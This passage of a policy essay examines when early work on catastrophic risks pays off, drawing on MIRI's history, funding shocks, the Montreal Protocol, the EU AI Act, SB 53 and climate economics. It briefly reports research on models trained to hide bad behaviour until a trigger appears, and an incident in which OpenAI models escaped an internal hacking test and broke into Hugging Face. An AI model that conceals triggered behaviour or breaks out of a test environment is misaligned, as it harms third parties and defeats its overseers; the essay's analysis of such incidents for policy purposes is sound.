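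MIRI had already changed its agenda several times, so it is hard to fault it for keeping its first agenda after the problem had changed. Language models that relied on gradient descent were improving quickly in those years, but MIRI avoided that method deliberately, in the hope of finding something safer. It also stopped within about four years, which isn't long for basic research. A stronger criticism is that MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders had little chance to find the flaw early or to learn from the failure afterwards.

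By its 2024 update, MIRI had made policy and communications its main priorities. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public had been more receptive than it expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI still thought an international halt was very unlikely, but considered every other plan even less likely to work.

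A dissenting note in the update argues that research is what MIRI does best and should remain a substantial part of its work. The dissenter wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and thought agent foundations theory could contribute to it. A reader on the EA Forum was more worried, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and put people off technical research.

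The defence of MIRI's early research is that it helped decide which questions others would ask. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a researcher there, compared eleven proposals for building safe AI. For each, he asked whether the model was being trained to pursue the right goal and, separately, whether it would adopt that goal. He also mentored Mark Xu, who wrote about whether ordinary training could produce a deceptive model. These questions were theoretical at the time. In 2024 Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, led experiments on models deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appeared. Standard safety training often failed to remove that behaviour.

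That is good evidence that theory can prepare people for experiments, but it doesn't prove that nobody would have asked the same questions once they had capable models to test. It is also much stronger evidence for the value of MIRI's published work than for that of its private work, which was the larger share.

### Research on what to work on

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argue that people trying to reduce existential risk should do more strategy research, which they define as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". It comes between research on values and research on tactics. For example, a strategy researcher might ask how to divide money between AI and pandemics, while a tactics researcher might ask how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments.

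They expect strategy research to be most useful when people agree on a goal and are unlikely to change it, but don't know how to reach it. Progress is slow at first because the questions are vague. It speeds up once researchers have clarified them, then slows again when only very hard or very detailed questions are left. By then, more effort should go into tactics.

Rozendal and colleagues don't want everyone to work on strategy at once, because specialists may be most useful in their current roles and trying out a tactic can also teach something about strategy. But they warn that acting too early can cause lasting harm, for instance by approaching the wrong politicians and making the subject look foolish.

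The two-danger example gives a rough idea of what such research is worth. Suppose the funder knows that one danger has a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, but not which is which. Her best choice is then an even split. A study certain to identify the more important danger would let her divide the money 80 to 20, so it would be worth up to 18% of her budget. If the study had only a 75% chance of being right, she would do best to spend 65% on the danger it identified, and the study would be worth only about 4.5% of her budget. That is still enough for a large study if her budget is $100 million, but a funder with $100,000 would have only about $4,500 to spend and should probably rely on existing studies.

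Real strategic questions are rarely as simple as this case. The argument also comes from people with a stake in it, since it served as a case for founding Convergence Analysis, which does this kind of research. The group has since published *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of questions meant to help people decide where money and staff should go. Such a list is most useful if someone will change a budget because of the answers, as Congress changed the asteroid target after NASA's 2003 study.

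### Arguments that reverse a plan

Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, calls an idea a "crucial consideration" if it would overturn a plan rather than adjust it. His example is a hiker who carefully works out how much water to carry, then notices that her compass needle has come loose and she may have been walking the wrong way. MIRI encountered a crucial consideration when Yudkowsky stopped believing that a more intelligent AI would be a more moral one. MIRI had been trying to speed up AI development, which it came to see as the main danger.

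A second consideration can reverse the first. Bostrom follows an argument about whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at a tiny scale:

- It could improve medicine and manufacturing, so fund it.
- It could also produce terrible weapons, so don't.
- Someone will develop it anyway, and careful people should get there first, so fund it.
- Careful people are already ahead, and more money would leave less time to prepare, so don't.
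- Nobody will prepare seriously until a big project starts, and an early project would take longer to finish, so fund it.
- It would be safer to have superintelligent AI first, because that could help to control nanotechnology, so don't.

He saw no reason to think that the argument ended with its latest step. Someone who changed her whole budget at every step would waste most of it.

Bostrom admitted he had no crisp answer but offered tentative advice. People should avoid hasty actions they can't undo, fund more analysis, and build up society's ability to think carefully about such questions. They should also change their minds less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because another may soon follow. In the two-danger example, suppose the funder has been spending 80% on the first danger when she hears an argument that the weights should be reversed. If she thinks the argument has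 a 60% chance of being right, she should cut the first danger's share to 44%, not to 20%.

Bostrom's advice, like Ord's, is harder to follow when a danger may be close.

### The risk of agreeing too much

If all funders follow a single list of priorities, they will all make the same mistake if the list is wrong. In the two-danger example, a field that puts 80% of its money into the wrong danger loses the equivalent of 56% of its budget. If half the funders have the order right and the other half have it backwards, the field's money is split evenly between the dangers, and the loss is only 18%. By this measure, following one list beats an even split only if the list has more than a 77% chance of being right.

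Funders could also agree to hedge, which would be better than relying on their mistakes to cancel out. Disagreement gives little protection if people get their views from the same few sources.

A field can also stake too much on one scenario. If everyone worked only on alignment, nobody would be ready for the other dangers described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, such as new weapons or a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends examining strategies under several possible futures, because neither experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. Similarly, MIRI suggested in 2020 that it might house several approaches to alignment because it no longer knew which was best.

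Relying on one funder is risky even when that funder has good priorities. By late December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year, of which $4.38 million (69%) came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). If Open Philanthropy had changed its mind, most of MIRI could have closed.

The FTX Future Fund shows how quickly such support can disappear. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, much of it for work on AI and pandemics. By September it had committed about $160 million. On 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. FTX's new managers later tried to recover money that some charities had already received.

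The damage reached groups that had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments to work on long-term risks while it considered how much less money would be available. Funders that looked independent were connected, because each had taken the other's money into account in its plans. The Future Fund's choice of projects had nothing to do with its failure, so better priorities wouldn't have saved its grantees, though a second source of income might have helped.

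### Where the new money is going

Much larger sums for AI have appeared since then. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, would commit $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to "AI resilience", meaning technical ways to reduce the risks of AI. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much each area would get, or by when. If AI resilience got only a tenth, that would be $2.5 billion, almost 17 times what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025.

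In the same month, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a five-year programme worth $500 million. They chose five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and the economy, and security. None of these is specifically about catastrophic risk, although security could include some of it.

Both announcements named broad subjects but gave no measure of success comparable to a percentage of asteroids. That may be reasonable at the start, since it leaves room to learn, but other funders can't easily see which gaps will remain. They may duplicate a grant or wait for one that never comes. If the OpenAI Foundation published even a rough funding split between its two areas, smaller donors could plan around it.

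Having more funders should make AI safety less dependent on Coefficient Giving. But the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion when the foundation announced the commitment. Its grantees would therefore depend on the success of one company, as the Future Fund's did. They might also hesitate to recommend that OpenAI slow down, because that could reduce the value of the shares that pay for their work.

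## When early policy lasts and when it is overtaken

A funder who presses for a law in year 0 risks leaving people with a bad law for decades, whereas people can ignore a bad study. Even a well-made law can become useless if the technology it describes has changed by the time the danger arrives.

### Knowing too little or acting too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and users depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

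The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that Collingridge's dilemma is often milder in practice. A new kind of engine may still burn familiar fuels and emit familiar pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the damage. Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case of his dilemma, but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran the plants, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. Parson calls the result a success, even counting the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths that experts project from Chernobyl.

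Parson expects more trouble from technologies with many uses, such as AI, especially when one name covers many different things. Legislators who tried to ban cloning ran into the same problem, because researchers easily got round their clumsy definitions. He concludes that governments will have to control some technologies before they understand them well, and should therefore write rules that they can later tighten, loosen or redirect. Technical bodies would have to make more of these decisions, and Parson accepts that this takes some power away from elected politicians.

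### The evidence dilemma

Recent AI safety reports call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term because researchers must prepare protections before they have clear evidence of dangerous capabilities. It focuses on protections that developers could quickly add to current systems, and leaves the most speculative dangers for later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, applies the term to governments, which may entrench policies that don't work if they act too soon or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

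The dilemma is less severe if a government can drop a rule it turns out not to need. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year for ten years and would prevent $50 billion of harm if the danger is real, while a later rule would prevent none. The early rule is worth adopting if the danger has more than a 20% chance of being real. Suppose also that a review after two years reveals whether the danger is real, and the government repeals the rule if it isn't. A needless rule then costs $2 billion instead of $10 billion, and the break-even chance falls to about 5%. The gain from being able to repeal the rule is a form of option value. But if the government fails to repeal needless rules after half of such reviews, their average cost is $6 billion and the break-even chance is 13%. A review date is therefore worth much less if politicians can't or won't act on what the review finds.

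### Proposals that wait for an event

Even a well-designed proposal needs political support. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon explained how proposals get it. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his account, problems, policies and politics develop separately, and major change becomes possible when they briefly come together in a "policy window". For instance, an accident might make people notice a problem when a proposal already exists and politicians have a reason to adopt it.

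Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) note that people may need to prepare a solution in advance because attention often moves on before anyone can work one out from scratch. They add that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. Starting late can be slow. For example, countries adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement more than five years after COVID-19 appeared. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are thoroughly developed, technically feasible and easy to carry out.

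The Nunn-Lugar programme is a good example of a proposal that was ready when a political opportunity arose. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised doubts about who would control tens of thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed letting the Pentagon spend up to $1 billion on aid to the Soviet Union, including help with its weapons. They withdrew the plan in November because many of their colleagues didn't want to vote for foreign aid during a recession.

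Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard had meanwhile been studying what could happen to the weapons. Their report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, came out that month, and Carter presented the findings to Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. The two senators then proposed a narrower plan that provided $400 million to help secure and destroy the weapons. The Senate passed it 86 to 8, and President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

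By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had no nuclear weapons left on their territory. Over two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Diplomacy and security assurances also mattered, and Russia would probably have retired some of the weapons anyway, but the programme paid for work that the new governments could hardly afford.

The report took months to write, but training the people who wrote it and funding the institutions where they worked took much longer. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation that supported the Harvard group, had been funding work on nuclear dangers since the early 1980s. This fits Ord's advice to build capacity first, though Nunn and Lugar would have had less to show their colleagues if the researchers had started the report only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The programme continued after the emergency, and Congress later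 extended it to biological threats and to countries outside the former Soviet Union.

### A treaty that countries could tighten

The Montreal Protocol had to last much longer because the chemicals it covers stay in the atmosphere for decades. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 countries agreed to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

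When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs were causing the ozone loss over Antarctica. The first limits were modest, but the countries agreed to review them at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from expert panels. Poorer countries had more time to comply than richer ones.

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze CFC use, then halve it by 1999 |
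| 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 |
| 1992 | End it by 1996 instead |
| 2016 | Reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many CFCs |

If countries fail to reach consensus, they can tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Tightening an existing limit is therefore much easier than widening the treaty's scope.

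The Montreal Protocol's scientific panel reported in its 2022 assessment that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the controlled ozone-destroying substances. It expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The original limits could not have achieved this recovery, because halving CFC use would still have let the chemicals build up. They were valuable because they created a treaty that countries could strengthen once the evidence improved.

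The early policy also had a bad side effect. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries could correct the mistake within the same treaty, but they didn't agree on limits until 2016, nearly thirty years after the treaty was signed.

CFCs were easier to control than AI. A few large companies made most of them, substitutes were possible, and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air. Carbon pricing, which affects almost every industry, has been much less successful. An AI treaty with the Montreal Protocol's review rules would still lack an equally clear measure of whether it was working.

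### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It banned a few uses and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as recruitment and medical devices. This approach suited a program that only ranked job applicants, but not ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and could rank applicants, write code or answer medical questions.

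Legislators added a separate chapter on general-purpose models to the EU AI Act during negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of those models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

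The high-risk duties, which had been central to the 2021 proposal, were due to start on the same day for uses such as recruitment and a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU postponed both dates with an amendment that took effect six days before the first of them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products. The EU's reasons were that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. So the rules that legislators added late came into force before the high-risk duties.

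Some of the early effort was probably wasted. EU legislators set a deadline for duties that depended on standards nobody had written, and companies that hurried to meet it may have to redo some of their work. The new deadlines might have the same problem, because the EU fixed the dates instead of tying them to the publication of standards.

But the early start also meant that lawmakers already had a bill to which they could add the later rules. The Act took about 40 months to go from proposal to law. If the Commission had started only after ChatGPT's release and the process had taken as long, the law would have entered into force around April 2026. With the same one-year delay, duties for general-purpose models would have begun in April 2027, about 20 months later than they did. A shorter law might have passed faster, so this is only a rough estimate of the time saved.

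The amendment postponed duties, but it also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment. Legislators could add it to a list of prohibited practices that already had penalties and enforcers.

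### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can make a promise much faster than a parliament can pass a law, but it can also withdraw the promise faster. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training of more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

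Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Under the new policy, it publishes plans for improving safety and reports on the risks of its models.

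The argument about competitors is reasonable, but companies were already competing in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

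The early promises still had some lasting influence. The safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires are much like the ones several companies had already written voluntarily. A company that makes a major change to its framework must publish its reasons, but the law doesn't require it to keep a promise to pause. A law that bound all the main developers would weaken the argument that pausing only helps competitors, at least for the competitors it covered.

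### The summer of 2026

Policymakers had several years of AI proposals to draw on when the public began paying attention. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to an investigation that Mission Local describes.

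Since January, SB 53 had required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The law mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, but only outside a safety evaluation. KQED points out that this excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

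The exclusion probably seemed sensible when legislators wrote it, because developers run such tests to find bad behaviour and might run fewer if they had to report every result. But this test harmed another company. Legislators could have exempted what happens inside a test while requiring developers to report anything that gets out.

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) had warned in January that SB 53 made companies disclose their intentions without requiring anyone to check their safety measures. It noted that SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required independent audits. Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

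Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nobody can test that claim, and he was running for Congress when he made it, but audits might well have helped. The outside investigators could study the attack only because OpenAI let them. They agreed to look at just 18 days of activity and not to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

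SB 53 at least gave people a law to improve. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed, among other things, to improve the reporting of serious incidents.

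Congress also had ideas ready, but not all of them fit the incident. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill therefore probably would not have applied to the attack that drew attention to it.

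The trouble may lie partly in how people had imagined the danger. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that SB 53, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice all dealt with loss of control over AI, but that the field had no agreed definition of it. They warned that without one, people could miss early warning signs, and proposed a scale running from incidents that are fairly easy to contain up to human extinction. The Hugging Face attack would probably fall near the bottom, where a reporting law is most useful because people can still learn from the incident.

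The EU was better placed, since its enforcement powers began less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But legislators had prepared those powers better than the organisation that would use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff.

### What has happened since October

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the American midterm elections on 3 November in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. In Kingdon's terms, the problem now has attention and there are plenty of proposals, but political conditions may still prevent a law.

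Several of those proposals build on earlier work. Anthropic's draft federal bill borrows language from California's law (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). On 19 November, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to widen incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At the start of December, none of these federal proposals had become law.

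The European Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This is a modest step, but the Commission could take it without waiting for a new law.

Earlier policy work had produced reporting systems, draft language and, in Europe, legal powers, but no US federal law and no duty in California to report the first major incident. Without that work, legislators in 2026 would have had to start by working out what to ask developers for.

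### Rules that can change

California's system for updating SB 53 is weaker than the Montreal Protocol's. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature must pass them. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly. That would have been faster, but it would have let one official decide which companies the law covers. A compromise would be to let an expert body make limited changes that take effect unless legislators reject them.

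A rule's trigger also affects whether it applies in time. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers that pass its computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year, so a company could build a dangerous model before it earned enough to be covered. Anthropic's framework for its draft law deals with this by also covering companies that train very large models and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Kill Switch Act would do worse, because it would cover a company only if it had earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering a system to others. By then the system may have been in use for months.

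Reporting duties are most useful when they cover near misses as well as disasters. Parson notes that civil aviation carefully tracks failures that kill nobody, so people can learn from them before a large one happens. SB 53 similarly requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but a company's own summary is a poor substitute for a prompt report of an actual break-in.

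Governments can also base powers on harm rather than on a particular technology. A duty to report any AI system that breaks into another company's computers would apply regardless of how the developer built the system or how much computing power it used. But officials could use broad powers against harmless products. The SAFE AI Act outline would limit its emergency power to serious and immediate dangers.

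### The case against early rules

Opponents of early regulation doubt that governments will correct their mistakes. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reports critics' argument that the evidence was too thin and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for dealing with demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The EU's experience partly supports this worry, because legislators set duties that neither companies nor governments were ready for.

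Mistakes can also spread when legislators reuse old language because it is ready and don't notice that the new law uses it for a different purpose. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). These thresholds may be reasonable for stopping a model, which is a drastic step, but they would be far too high for deciding which incidents to report. By early November, none of the incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts.

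A federal law could make such mistakes harder to fix if it stopped states from trying other approaches. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revised plan would override only weaker state laws. That would burden companies with several sets of rules, but states could close gaps in the federal law without waiting for Congress to find time to amend it after the next incident.

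## What climate policy shows about acting early

Climate policy has a longer record than AI policy. Governments began negotiating over climate change around 1990, so people can now compare some early decisions with their results. Climate change is an easier case than most catastrophic risks, because it builds up over decades and scientists can measure it as it happens.

### A low price now or deep cuts now

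Economists often express the urgency of cutting emissions as a carbon price, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. In models by the economist William Nordhaus, the best price starts low and rises over the century, so most of the cuts come later. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review for the British government, recommended strong cuts immediately. He estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5% of world output every year, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1%.

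Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, argued that Stern's conclusion depended on a very low discount rate, 1.4% a year. The table shows what $1 million of future damage is worth today at that rate and at 4.5%.

| Discount rate | Damage in 50 years | In 100 years | In 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | $499,000 | $249,000 | $62,000 |
| 4.5% | $111,000 | $12,300 | $150 |

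Damage a century away counts 20 times as much at a discount rate of 1.4% as at 4.5%. Spending $100,000 today to prevent it makes sense at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Accounts of Nordhaus's rate differ. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* gives 4.3%, while the Cato Institute gives a baseline of 5.5%.

Both economists built their rates from the same formula:

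discount rate = *δ* + *η* × *g*.

Here *δ* is the discount for time alone, *g* is the growth of income per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Stern used 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%, and Nordhaus used 1.5% + 2 × 2% = 5.5%. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they are born later. His 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy the benefit, about 9.5% per century. Nordhaus wanted a rate close to what people earn on investments, because a society that accepts a lower return on climate policy could leave its descendants richer by investing elsewhere. That argument is weaker for a catastrophe that would destroy the investments too.

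In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right one than they usually admitted. This uncertainty favours early action. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1.4% or 4.5%, the $1 million of damage in 100 years is worth about $131,000 on average. A single rate of 2.1% gives the same value, well below the midpoint of 2.95%. The lower rate accounts for most of the average, much as the smaller total of work did in Cotton-Barratt's model.

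### A price that starts high and falls

Nordhaus's standard model leaves out most of the uncertainty about how bad climate damage will be. Daniel, Litterman and Wagner (2019) built a model around that uncertainty in *Declining CO2 price paths*. At several dates between 2015 and 2300, people in the model learn whether the climate is more or less fragile than they expected, then decide how much to cut emissions. They may also cross a tipping point, after which the damage is permanent.

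Bad news about the climate is worse if it comes late, because people have less time to respond. Early emissions cuts therefore work as insurance. This insurance becomes less valuable as people learn how fragile the climate is and as clean technology gets cheaper, so the best carbon price starts high, may rise briefly and then falls.

Most climate models use one number for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike being richer at one time than another. Raising that number makes people in the model more afraid of risk, but also less willing to give up money for richer descendants, so the carbon price can drop almost to zero. Daniel and colleagues also separated the two attitudes, and in their model greater fear of risk raises the price.

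They then calculated the cost of delay as the extra consumption people would need during the delay to end up as well off as if action had started in 2015. A one-year delay costs about $1 trillion, a five-year delay about $24 trillion and a ten-year delay about $100 trillion. Doubling the delay from five years to ten roughly quadruples the cost.

These figures are for a delay in which nobody cuts emissions at all, so they overstate the cost of a slow start. They also depend heavily on the probability of catastrophe used in the model. The base case sets the danger point at 6°C of warming, which Daniel and colleagues themselves call "at best unduly conservative" and "at worst arbitrary".

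Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen reply in *Commit to a Credible Path of Rising CO2 Prices* that the price should rise over time. Damage from warming grows as the economy does, and learning about the climate only slows the rise in the price. But a rising price can still start high, so this objection does not by itself support a low price today.

The original dispute has narrowed as well. According to *CO2 as a Risky Asset*, the optimal policy in Nordhaus's model still allows more warming than the Paris Agreement does, but other researchers made the model consistent with a 1.5°C limit by updating its damage estimates and discount rate.

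Uncertainty about how fragile the climate is favours early action, because people already know the remedy. Cutting emissions helps whether the climate proves fragile or robust, whereas Szilárd's experiments in the 1930s would have helped only if he had chosen the right material. In other cases, uncertainty often favours waiting, since a funder may choose the wrong remedy or want to keep her options open.

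### Why an expensive option can come first

There are two separate reasons to start early on some expensive ways of cutting emissions, even though a simple plan would rank every option by cost per tonne and start with the cheapest.

Early investment can lower later costs through learning by doing. Manufacturers often find that the cost of a product falls by a similar percentage each time the total number they have ever made doubles. Suppose a solar panel costs $5 per watt when the world has built 1 gigawatt (a billion watts), the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, and buyers will pay only $1 per watt. The cost reaches $1 after about 148 gigawatts, and getting there takes roughly $64 billion in subsidies. By 1,480 gigawatts, buyers have saved about $510 billion compared with paying $1 per watt. The first investor may receive little of that money, because competitors and foreign buyers share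 the benefit, so companies left to themselves will invest too little.

The other reason would apply even if costs never fell. In *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017) point out that most emissions cuts require long-lasting equipment, such as power stations and railways, and that people can replace it only so fast. Retrofitting every building in a country within three months would cost far more than doing it over thirty years, because there aren't enough skilled builders.

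If the yearly cost of retrofitting a country's buildings rises with the square of the pace, doing the work evenly over the last 15 years before a deadline costs twice as much as spreading it evenly over 30. Even if the money saved by waiting earns 4.5% a year, starting late costs 36% more in today's money.

For this reason, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues find that it can be better to spend $25 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide in industry than $15 in buildings. Industry is more expensive to clean up and has more emissions to remove, so it needs more time. They also compare their model with the usual method, which chooses each year's cuts separately. Under the usual method, the best first-year plan is to spend $100 billion and cut about 12 billion tonnes, some 40% of global emissions, which is hardly possible. Under their model, it is to spend $300 billion and cut less than 1 billion tonnes.

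A government that judged its first year only by emissions would think early spending on slow projects was wasted. An article on VoxEU distinguishes the argument for starting such projects early from learning by doing, for which its example is offshore wind. A railway may never get cheaper to build, but it still takes years to finish, so it has serial depth.

### How solar power became cheap

Solar power is the best example of early spending that paid off. Bell Labs, an American research company, demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The cell was far too expensive for ordinary use, but from 1958 manufacturers had a small market in satellites, which needed their own source of electricity. After the 1973 oil crisis, the American government paid for research and bought panels in successive batches, each with stricter requirements.

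Japan began its own research programme in 1974, and Japanese firms put small solar cells in calculators. In 1994 the government started paying about half the cost of rooftop systems. It reduced the subsidy as prices fell and ended it in 2005, by which time a system cost about two-thirds less.

Germany created a much larger market. A law passed in 2000 guaranteed owners of new solar panels about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, several times the price of ordinary electricity. The rate for new panels fell each year, which pushed manufacturers to cut costs. By 2012 Germany had about a third of the world's solar capacity.

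Chinese companies grew by supplying that market. Shi Zhengrong, who earned his doctorate at a leading solar laboratory in Australia, founded Suntech in 2001 with money from the city of Wuxi. Other companies followed and built bigger factories with large loans from state banks. By the early 2020s, China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels.

Max Roser's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020) gives the prices for 1976 and 2019 in the table. The other figures are rounded.

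| Year | Price of a solar module per watt, in 2019 dollars | World solar capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | $106 | Less than 0.001 gigawatts |
| 2000 | About $5 | About 1 gigawatt |
| 2010 | About $2 | About 40 gigawatts |
| 2019 | $0.38 | About 580 gigawatts |

Capacity passed 1,800 gigawatts in 2024. Since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Neither forecasters nor the governments that paid for the policy foresaw how well it would work.

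Shi's career also supports Ord's case for capacity building. Neither Shi's teachers in Australia nor the people who funded the laboratory could have known that one of its graduates would help make solar panels cheap.

### What the subsidies caused

Solar panels might have become cheaper without subsidies. Manufacturers borrowed materials and methods from the computer chip industry, which was improving independently, and they already sold panels to people far from the grid. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so growing production may be partly an effect of falling prices rather than their cause.

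Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, broke the cost of solar modules down into factors such as the amount of silicon, cell efficiency and factory size. They credited policies that expanded the market with about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012, mainly because bigger markets encouraged private research and larger factories. Learning by doing, in the narrow sense of workers and managers getting better with practice, contributed less. Public and private research was the most important cause overall, but factory size became almost as important after 2001.

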